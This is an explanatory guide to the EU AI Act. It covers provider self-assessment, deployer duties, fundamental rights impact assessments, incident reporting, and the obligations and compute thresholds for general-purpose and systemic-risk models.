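Providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas of listed high-risk uses. The objection is that a company with money at stake decides whether its own hiring or grading tool is fair, and the people the tool affects have no part in the decision. The company has usually also decided whether the tool is high-risk, so an error or a convenient interpretation can go unnoticed at both stages.

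The European Commission's *Recital 125* page explains why lawmakers considered it appropriate to limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". Professional certifiers have experience in product safety, but the listed uses pose different kinds of risk. Lift inspectors have established ways to test a brake, but there is no comparable routine for checking whether an automated essay grader is unfair to immigrant pupils. Requiring a certificate for every hiring, credit and education tool while few notified bodies existed would also delay good systems along with bad ones.

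Outside assessment is not fully independent. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private assessors that have contracts with the companies they assess. Still, a notified body can refuse a certificate and must inform the other notified bodies when it does, whereas a company that assesses itself can lower its own expectations.

Certifiers' inexperience justifies delaying outside assessment, but it is a poor reason to rule it out permanently. They won't learn to assess hiring tools if they never receive any. Lawmakers accepted self-assessment for face recognition only where the provider follows standards, apparently because a company that assesses itself should at least not set the criteria. Yet they allow self-assessment for exam grading and asylum decisions even when the provider follows no standards. A shortage of assessors explains this difference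 better than any difference in risk.

Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend all or part of the Annex VII procedure to the other listed uses without a new law, though the Parliament or the Council can object. The Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It will have little direct evidence of how well internal control works until authorities have inspected self-assessed systems, which the rules cover only from December 2027. If the inspections find problems, the Commission could begin with systems that people can't avoid by going elsewhere, such as those for asylum applications and public benefits, and require a notified body to check only their technical documentation.

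## Duties after a high-risk system is in use

A provider can test a high-risk system before sale, but it usually can't watch how its customers use it. Article 26 of the AI Act therefore gives deployers duties of their own. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the Lyon retailer that bought the CV-sorting tool has to:

- take measures to ensure that its staff use the tool as the instructions prescribe;
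- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (a recruiter who needs a director's permission to overrule a ranking lacks the authority);
- ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, so it shouldn't feed Polish CVs to a tool that reads only French;
- monitor the tool and, where relevant, tell the provider what it finds;
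- keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them.

If the retailer also used AI to evaluate its existing staff, it would first have to inform them and their representatives. Article 26 doesn't require their consent, though national law may give a works council more say.

A deployer must stop using a system if it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. It must also alert the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. For example, a retailer that notices that its hiring tool never shortlists anyone over 50 must stop using the tool and report the problem, rather than wait for an update.

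Keeping a hiring tool's logs for six months may not be enough, because rejected applicants may take longer to discover a pattern of discrimination. The retention period also has to suit the system's purpose, so a careful employer would keep the logs until the time limit for discrimination claims has passed, as far as data protection law allows.

Some deployers have different duties. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. Public authorities must check that the provider has registered a system, and may not use it if it isn't registered. Police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect must request permission from a judge or a comparable authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need permission for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. This exception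 probably covers much ordinary police work, such as identifying a robber filmed by a shop camera.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that use systems from the Annex III list, except systems for critical infrastructure. It also applies to anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

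A town hall that sorts CVs with the Dublin company's tool must therefore do an assessment, but the Lyon retailer doesn't have to, even though the tool could treat the retailer's applicants unfairly in the same way. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), the Spanish consumer organisation CECU criticises this limited scope and the minimal procedural safeguards, and calls for active public participation. Under the Act's recitals, deployers "could" involve representatives of the people affected, but Article 27 doesn't require them to.

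Most of these deployers must also do a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That assessment covers the risks of processing personal data, so it overlaps with the fundamental rights assessment on matters such as what the system does with people's records. It may include little about whether staff can catch a wrong recommendation. Since the EU's 2026 amendment, a deployer may refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment in the fundamental rights assessment or copy them into it. Some organisations combine the two documents entirely, as in DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page Catalan form.

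The AI Office has drafted a questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments, with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. It follows the order of Article 27 and comes with a draft notice on who has to do an assessment and when. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and some deployers will test the draft on their own systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Once the questionnaire is final, deployers will have to complete it and send it to the market surveillance authority.

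Many deployers will need help assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed providers, deployers and experts and found that many don't know how to do this systematically, according to EUAA's *FRA report calls for effective fundamental rights assessment of high-risk AI* (2025).

### A completed assessment for a benefits tool

Suppose a Slovenian town buys a tool, trained on past decisions, that recommends whether to grant or refuse each application for a housing allowance. A caseworker makes the decision. The town first runs the tool on 500 old applications, 300 of them from people who were entitled to the allowance. The tool recommends refusing 12 of those 300, or 4%. Nine of the 12 are among the 60 entitled applicants with irregular incomes, such as seasonal workers, so the error rate in that group is 15%.

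The town's assessment might read as follows, in shortened form:

| What Article 27 requires | The town's answer |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | Caseworkers receive a recommendation on each complete application for a housing allowance. They don't use the tool to look for fraud. |
| The period and frequency of use | Three years from January 2028, for about 4,000 applications a year |
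| The people and groups it is likely to affect | Applicants and their households, especially people with irregular incomes, people without a written lease and people who need an interpreter |
| The specific risks of harm to them | Wrongful refusals that lead to rent arrears or eviction; more errors for seasonal workers, many of whom are migrants; refusals that applicants can't understand |
| Human oversight | Before seeing a recommendation to refuse, the caseworker records their own view. They can overrule the tool without asking a manager. |
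| Measures if the risks materialise | An officer who doesn't use the tool reviews complaints within ten days. The town pays what it owes from the original date, and suspends the tool if complaints overturn more than 5% of a month's refusals. |

At the pilot's error rate, the tool would wrongly recommend about 96 refusals a year. The town therefore decides to send people with irregular incomes straight to a caseworker, which should reduce the number to about 24.

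Article 27 doesn't prescribe a way to rate the risks. The town could borrow one from *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), which is ethics advice for EU-funded researchers, not official guidance. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes the method as rating likelihood and severity on four levels, separately for each right, without numerical scores or averages. This suits the benefits tool, because good data security doesn't make up for an eviction. Public authorities can also use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which the civil-society group ECNL wrote with the Danish Institute for Human Rights. It divides the work into five phases.

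The town doesn't have to wait for approval after notifying the authority, and Article 27 sets no level of risk at which it must stop using the tool. If it had kept sending seasonal workers' applications through the tool, the form would still have been complete. The assessment is most useful if the town does it before signing the contract, while it can still demand changes or choose another product.

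The deployer must update the assessment when one of the answers changes, for instance if it starts using the tool for childcare benefits. As a public authority, it must also include a summary of the findings when it registers its use in the EU database. Banks and insurers don't register as deployers, so their customers may never learn what an assessment found.

### The right to an explanation

If the town refuses a woman's application, Article 86 entitles her to ask it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (RGPD, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on her. She must also believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, but she doesn't have to prove that harm first.

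A useful answer would tell her that the tool recommended refusal because it counted her sister's income as part of the household's, and that the caseworker checked the address register and agreed. She could then show that the two keep separate households. It wouldn't be enough to tell her that "an AI system supported our decision." BEUC, the European consumer organisation, takes the same view of the article's purpose in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), arguing that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

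The right has several limits:

- It covers only decisions based on the output of a system on the Annex III list. A town could argue that its caseworker ignored the recommendation, which is one more reason to keep the logs.
- It doesn't cover safety components in critical infrastructure, and other EU or national law can restrict it, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes.
- The deployer owes the explanation, but may not know why the model produced its output. It depends on what the provider disclosed in the instructions.
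- It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

The last limit matters because the GDPR already gives people a right to information about automated decisions. The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because of that older right. This is a fair point about decisions that a machine makes alone, and the SCHUFA judgment extended the GDPR's rules to some scores that another company acts on. But where a caseworker really weighs the recommendation, the GDPR right may not apply, and Article 86 then gives the applicant a new right. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, although the rules that classify systems as high-risk start later.

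### Monitoring by the provider

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can check whether it still complies. This can reveal patterns that a single customer would miss. One town may see five wrongful refusals of tenants without a written lease in a year and dismiss them, while a provider with 40 such customers could see 200 and recognise a fault. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155* page, the analysis should also cover how the system interacts with other software and devices, where relevant.

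Much of the data has to come from deployers, but Article 26 requires them to inform the provider only "where relevant". The provider of the benefits tool would benefit from contracts that require towns to report every recommendation their staff overrule.

The provider must include its monitoring plan in the technical documentation. The 2024 Act required the Commission to set a binding template for the plan, but in 2026 the European Union replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. This gives providers more flexibility, but the rules for listed uses start only three months after that deadline.

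### Reporting serious incidents

The provider must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. An incident is serious if the AI system's malfunction or other failure directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

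The report is due immediately once the provider establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page also sets outer limits, which run from the day of awareness. If the provider learned of each of these incidents on 6 March 2028, it would have to report by the following dates:

| Incident | Limit | Last day |
|---|---|---|
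| An AI system that controls a city's water supply destroys the main pumps | 2 days, for critical infrastructure | 8 March |
| A system that ranks emergency calls gives a heart attack low priority, and the patient dies | 10 days, for a death | 16 March |
| The benefits tool recommends refusing Roma applicants more often because of their surnames, in breach of EU law on racial equality | 15 days, the general limit | 21 March |

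The provider of the benefits tool would have only two days to report the discrimination if it were a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach that harms people's collective interests in several member states, so a provider that sells the same tool in three countries may have much less time. It is also hard to say when a provider becomes aware of discrimination that shows up only in statistics. The day an analyst confirms the pattern is a reasonable starting point, but an authority might choose the day of the first credible complaint.

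Deployers that identify a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If they can't reach the provider, the reporting rules apply to them instead. The reporting deadlines run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. This probably refers to cases where the deployer has to report, but it could also mean that the provider's deadline can start before the provider knows about the incident. Providers can protect themselves by requiring customers to report incidents to them within a day.

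The provider may submit an incomplete first report if a full one follows. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that wants to repair the emergency-call system overnight should therefore notify them first and keep a copy of the faulty version. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

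Under Article 73, providers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own rules on injuries and deaths. Providers of systems that the AI Office supervises report to that office, and makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have separate duties for incidents. The Commission issued draft guidance on Article 73 on 26 September 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), almost two months after the Act's deadline for it.

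### When a deployer or reseller becomes the provider

The town could acquire all of a provider's duties without meaning to. The European Commission's *Article 25* page sets out three ways in which this happens to a deployer, distributor or other third party:

- **It puts its own name on a high-risk system.** A regional IT company that resells the benefits tool under its own brand becomes the provider. It can agree by contract that the original maker will do some of the work.
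- **It substantially modifies a high-risk system.** If the town retrains the tool on its own cases and the provider didn't plan for this, the change probably qualifies. So does using the tool to select people for fraud investigations.
- **It gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.** This happens if the town sets up a general office assistant to judge who is entitled to an allowance.

The third way is the easiest to do by accident, because a written instruction to the assistant may be enough. The town would then need technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment for software it didn't build.

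The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. The 2024 Act already required it to supply the necessary information and reasonably expected technical access. Under the 2026 amendment, the documentation it hands over must, where relevant, be sufficient to assess whether the system meets a provider's obligations. The original provider must also disclose known limitations, such as poor results for applicants with irregular incomes, and give targeted access for testing.

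A new provider could use that access to run its own test cases, but it can't necessarily demand the source code or training data, because the original provider may still protect its trade secrets. The amendment also allows fines for breaching these duties.

The exemption for original providers that clearly rule out high-risk use makes little sense for a system that was high-risk from the start, so the maker of the benefits tool probably couldn't use it against the IT company. The maker of a general office assistant can use the exemption, and one clear sentence in its terms may be enough. A town that used such an assistant to judge applications would then have to prove that the system complies. It would have no right to the system's documentation, so in most cases it couldn't prove this.

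## General-purpose models and the duties of every provider

A CV-sorting tool, a benefits tool and an office assistant may all run on the same language model. Chapter V of the AI Act therefore gives the model's provider duties of its own, whatever its customers build. Unlike the high-risk rules, which do not yet apply, these duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models. Providers of models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

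### Which models count

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform many distinct tasks, but gives developers no test for this. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest one. A model is probably general-purpose if it meets both of these conditions:

- Its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) to train it.
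- It can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

Developers typically need about that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on a large amount of data. The Commission raised the figure after a public consultation because several of the models on which it had based its first proposal were non-commercial research projects.

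The test is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even if its developer used 10²⁴ operations to train it, while a model below the 10²³ threshold is general-purpose if it can do many different things well. This second exception could become important because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The computation used to train the large model doesn't count, so a capable small model can stay below the threshold.

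The Commission doesn't appear to have revised the guidelines. In May 2026 its page *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the text of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two 2026 dates for the guidelines but describes the same threshold, so the dates are probably mistakes.

### Estimating training compute

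For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute with one formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model processes. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. If the developer trains on the same text ten times, its tokens count ten times.

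For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the calculation is 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴. The table compares it with other models. The first two are among the European Commission's examples, and the other two are invented.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Compared with 10²³ | Compared with 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | Below, at 75% | Below, at less than 1% |
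| Very small, with far more data | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | Just above | Below, at about 1% |
| Mid-sized | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63 times as much | Below, at 63% |
| Very large | 400 billion | 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 480 times as much | 4.8 times as much |

The model with 600 million parameters exceeds the lower threshold and the one with 3.8 billion doesn't, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model exceeds it. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to have systemic risk, and its provider has further duties.

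The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so a developer who enters the total will overestimate the compute. A developer can instead multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. One image model in the guidelines took 200,000 chip-hours to train on chips with a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 50% utilisation, this comes to 1.08 × 10²³ operations. The Commission accepts an error margin of 30%, so the model could be above or below the threshold.

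Developers also count different computation towards each threshold. For the lower one, they count only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters. For the higher one, they must add other computation that improves the model, such as generating private synthetic training data, including any samples they later throw away. Safety tests and failed experiments don't count towards either.

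### When fine-tuning creates a new provider

A company that places a model on the EU market under its own name is the model's provider, whether customers get it through a download, a programming interface or a chatbot. Purely internal use can also count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU market in its terms, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU becomes the model's provider instead. The company must then document a model it didn't train, so a start-up should read the terms before choosing a model.

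Companies often fine-tune someone else's model, or train it further on their own data. Under the guidelines, they become the provider of the modified model only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

For example, if a company in Warsaw trained the 70-billion-parameter model above on another 100 billion tokens of Polish legal text, it would use 6 × 70 billion × 100 billion = 4.2 × 10²² operations, less than 1% of the original training compute. It would need to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach a third of that compute.

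The answer can change if the company doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it. It must then compare its own compute with a third of 10²³, or with a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk. The Warsaw company's 4.2 × 10²² is above the first threshold, about 3.3 × 10²², so it would become a provider. It should therefore look for the original model's parameter and token counts before relying on this rule.

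A fine-tuner that becomes a provider has to document only its changes and the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Act presumes the modified one does too, and the fine-tuner takes on the extra duties.

The law blog Technology's Legal Edge reports cases in which fine-tuning on fairly small data sets quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities. This is a good objection, because the legal question is how much the model changed, which the amount of computation doesn't directly measure. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training computation and calls the rule forward-looking. Since the rule is only indicative, the Commission could still treat a modification that used little computation but drastically changed the model as a new model, though the fine-tuner would have little warning.

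### The four duties in Article 53

The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out what each provider must do. The last column shows what companies promise if they sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025.

| Duty | For whom | Content | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The AI Office, on request | Architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use | A standard Model Documentation Form; signatories keep old versions for ten years |
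| Information for downstream developers | Companies that build the model into their systems | Intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications, integration needs, and the type and origin of the data | An answer to requests for more information, normally within 14 days |
| Copyright policy | The provider's own staff and contractors | How the provider complies with EU copyright law, including opt-outs | A chapter of specific measures |
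| Summary of training content | The public | The sources of the training data, on an official template | Nothing, since the template is compulsory for everyone |

Providers must give downstream developers the required information without waiting for a request. The Dublin company that makes the CV-sorting tool could use this information to check, for instance, whether the provider considers the model suitable for assessing people. The company still has to test the finished tool, because the model's documentation can't show how well the tool ranks applicants.

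### Copyright and the right to opt out

A 2019 EU directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content. Rights holders can opt out by reserving their rights, and for online content they must do so in a machine-readable way. Article 53 of the AI Act requires a provider's copyright policy to identify and respect these reservations. Under recital 106, this applies even if the provider trained the model outside the EU.

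The Code's copyright chapter turns this into practical commitments. Signatories write down their policy and put named people in charge of it. When crawling the web, they don't bypass paywalls, and they exclude sites that courts or public authorities have found to infringe copyright persistently and on a commercial scale. They follow robots.txt, a file website owners use to tell crawlers what they may collect, and other widely used signals. They also take measures against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected works, and give rights holders a contact point for complaints.

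A robots.txt file applies only to the website that hosts it, so it doesn't protect copies of a work elsewhere. A novelist can block crawlers from her own site but not from a fan's page that quotes three chapters. Signals attached to the work itself would help her more, but developers would have to agree on how to read them.

### What the training summary has to contain

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the three parts of the summary template. The first identifies the provider, the model and the broad types of data. The second lists the data sources: public and private data sets, web content the provider crawled, user data, synthetic data and any other sources. In the third, the provider explains how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

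According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the summary of training data must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning. For crawled content, the provider names its crawlers and lists the top 10% of the domains it scraped, by amount of content. Smaller firms may list fewer. Many of the smaller data sets need only a general description.

The template uses very wide bands for quantities, and the middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Maynard concludes in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the questions about sources reveal real differences between providers, but the bands often group very different models together.

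### Open-source models and representatives

Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for downstream developers. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, because releasing a model's weights reveals little about that data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

Many models that their makers call open don't qualify. The provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission rejects licences that:

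- allow only research or non-commercial use;
- require a separate licence above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licences have done;
- charge for commercial use while academic use is free.

The licence may contain proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, and the provider may sell optional support. But the Commission treats the provider as charging for the model if it is available only on a website that shows paid advertisements.

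The exemption could leave a company that builds on an open model without the information it needs. If the company is building a high-risk system, it can invoke a separate rule that requires model suppliers to agree in writing on information and access. That rule may be hard to enforce against a volunteer project whose model the company downloaded.

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it releases a model there. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. It must give up the role if it believes the provider is breaching its obligations. Open-source providers are exempt under the conditions above, so a non-EU developer of a small open model may have to publish a summary of its training content but not appoint a representative.

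### What signing the Code gives

The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). For signatories, the AI Office mainly checks whether they keep their commitments, and the Commission may take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. Bertuzzi's *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (2026) reports that since January 2026 signatories have also had a task force with the AI Office on how to apply the Code.

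Following the Code of Practice gives a signatory good evidence of compliance but, as with other codes of practice, no presumption of conformity. A company that signs the Code and then ignores it gains nothing. The Code is a temporary substitute until harmonised standards exist for models.

Companies that don't sign the Code have the same legal duties. They must explain their own measures to the AI Office, for example by comparing them with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. A company may sign individual chapters, but has to prove compliance with the rest by other means.

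### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported 26 companies among the first signatories in August 2025. By September 2026, the Commission's list had 21 full signatories. Some early signatories, such as Accexible, were no longer listed, and the Commission gave no reason on the page.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, Domyn, Fastweb, Almawave, LINAGORA, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
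| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |

Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign the Code, as PPC Land reported. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta did sign the separate 2026 code on marking AI-generated content. xAI said it supported AI safety but considered the Code's copyright provisions an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. Like Meta, large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek aren't on the list of signatories.

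The complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some basis. Article 53 doesn't mention a 14-day limit or a complaints contact, for example. But the Code is voluntary, and a company that finds a measure excessive may propose an equally effective alternative. Before the Code took effect, people in the creative industries feared that many developers would skip the copyright chapter, according to PYMNTS. Of the companies that signed any part of the Code, only xAI has skipped it.

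### How complete the published summaries are

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries by the best-known developers. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, but found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They scored all five on up to 242 points.

The Swiss model Apertus did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. The document's answer to whether Microsoft had used public data to train the model was that Microsoft follows the laws on personal information.

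The group has continued the count through AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker:

| Date | Summaries found | Graded | Models apparently missing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 | 5 | Not counted |
| August 2026 | 39 | 38 | 20 |
| December 2026 | 80 | 64 | 46 |

The power to impose fines began on 2 August 2026, so the prospect of enforcement probably explains part of the increase. The summaries are still thin. Of the 64 the lab had graded by December, 27 got a D+ or worse for usefulness and only 11 got a B+ or better. Those 11 came from Adobe and smaller developers such as Pleias and Hugging Face. All six from OpenAI and all eight from Anthropic got a D+.

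These grades reflect the lab's judgement of what matters and count optional fields as compulsory, so a poor grade doesn't prove a breach. The number of missing summaries is also preliminary, since one document may cover several versions of a model. The specific gaps in the summaries are better evidence. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) reports that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most said they used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but not which version, so nobody can check which pages that version contained.

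Signing the Code doesn't reliably indicate whether a company publishes summaries. By December the lab had found summaries from Meta and DeepSeek, which haven't signed, but none from four signatories: Almawave, IBM, ServiceNow and WRITER.

### What rights holders and developers object to

Even a complete summary often won't tell rights holders whether a developer used their work. A photographer with a small website, for example, is unlikely to find it among the top 10% of domains. Recital 107 asks for a summary that is broad in scope rather than technically detailed, so that providers can protect trade secrets. That is a fair reason not to list every page, but it doesn't excuse leaving out the names of crawlers, as Mistral and some others did, because the photographer needs those names to block the crawlers.

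An author's opt-out may also come too late for works already in a model. Retraining a large model for each objection would be very expensive, and the Commission doesn't require providers to retrain models from before August 2025 where this is impossible or disproportionately burdensome. Providers must disclose and justify such cases.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It began to use its powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent model providers its first formal information requests, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Frankfurter Buchmesse 2026* (Dupuy, 2026) reports that specialists at the Frankfurt book fair that October said the rules help rights holders on paper but lack penalties for developers. Strictly speaking, they were wrong about the penalties,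 but a fine doesn't compensate authors, who need a licence or a lawsuit under copyright law to get money for past use.

Developers mostly object to the cost and uncertainty of opt-outs. In *Copyright & AI*, written for a technology industry project, Wham (2026) warns that compulsory but ineffective opt-out tools would make AI development harder and more expensive, and prefers international standards. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out system against a duty to license every work. He also wants standard machine-readable reservations, with clear criteria for when they are valid. Rights holders would also benefit from such a standard, provided developers can't delay it until it is no longer needed.

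In March 2026 the European Parliament called for further rules to protect creative works from AI training, as Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026) reports.

The legal basis for the opt-out system is also before the EU's Court of Justice, in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. In November 2026 an Advocate General, who advises the court, argued that training a language model involves copying protected works, but found no conflict with the normal exploitation of those works and no unreasonable harm to rights holders (Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). On that view, the exception for text and data mining can cover training, and a rights holder who hasn't opted out has little ground to object. Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical because nothing suggests that Google trained its models on this publisher's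 articles, so the court may leave the point open.

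## General-purpose models with systemic risk

The duties in Article 53 mostly concern documents and copyright. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risk that their models could cause large-scale harm, which the AI Act calls systemic risk. A systemic risk must be specific to these models' high-impact capabilities and significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could foreseeably harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale, for example through the many products that run on the same model.

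### How a model enters the class

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

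A model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is only presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and a model below that threshold can still match the most advanced ones. In that case, Article 52 as worded requires the provider to notify the Commission, though few companies are likely to do so unprompted.

The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission from the day the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that this can be before training ends. Suppose a laboratory in Toulouse decides on 1 March 2027 to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Training will take nearly five times as much computation as the threshold, so the laboratory already knows that the model will cross it. It should notify the Commission by 15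 March, even if training lasts until the summer.

The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception, but it has to prove this. According to the European Commission, it may argue that the model can't match the most advanced ones or that it poses no systemic risk for other reasons. The extra duties apply until the Commission informs the provider that it accepts the argument.

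The Commission designates models using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the size of the training data, benchmark results, access to tools and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact because of its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider from six months after the designation, but only for new reasons.

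### How many models exceed the threshold

Tech Jack Solutions reports that in April 2026 the research group Epoch AI counted 12 notable models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Epoch AI had already identified more than 30 in June 2025, so the later count probably uses a narrower definition, and the true number is probably well above 30. All such counts are estimates, because most companies don't publish their training compute. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, which would give a firmer count.

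### Whether training compute still tracks capability

More computation still tends to produce a better model, but a given amount now produces a better model than it used to. If improved methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year, a level that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take about 3.7 × 10²³ in 2027, far below the threshold.

Whether this is a gap depends on the purpose of the rule. The Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, so abilities that were exceptional in 2024 may no longer count as high-impact in 2027. That comparison makes little sense for some dangers. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a rival releases a better model. The danger may even grow as training a similar model becomes affordable to many more people.

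Computation spent running a model is a separate problem, because it doesn't count towards the threshold. Suppose a model writes a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) in 2% of its attempts. An attacker who pays for 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of getting at least one that works, and can find it by trying them all. The model's training compute is the same whether the attacker pays for one attempt or 100.

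The European Commission called training compute an "imperfect proxy" when it set the lower threshold for general-purpose models. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reports that the Commission's Joint Research Centre has studied compute thresholds, benchmarks and reach as ways to classify models. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the systemic-risk threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms and hardware, but the 2026 amendment left it at 10²⁵.

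The best argument for the threshold is that a developer can calculate compute before training begins, whereas benchmark results come later and depend on how hard the tester tries. The threshold therefore works well as an early warning for large training runs, but badly for small, very capable models, which the Commission can designate only if it notices them. Regular capability tests of models below 10²⁵ floating-point operations would do more to identify these models than changing the threshold.

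### The four duties

*Article 55* requires providers of models with systemic risk to:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm;
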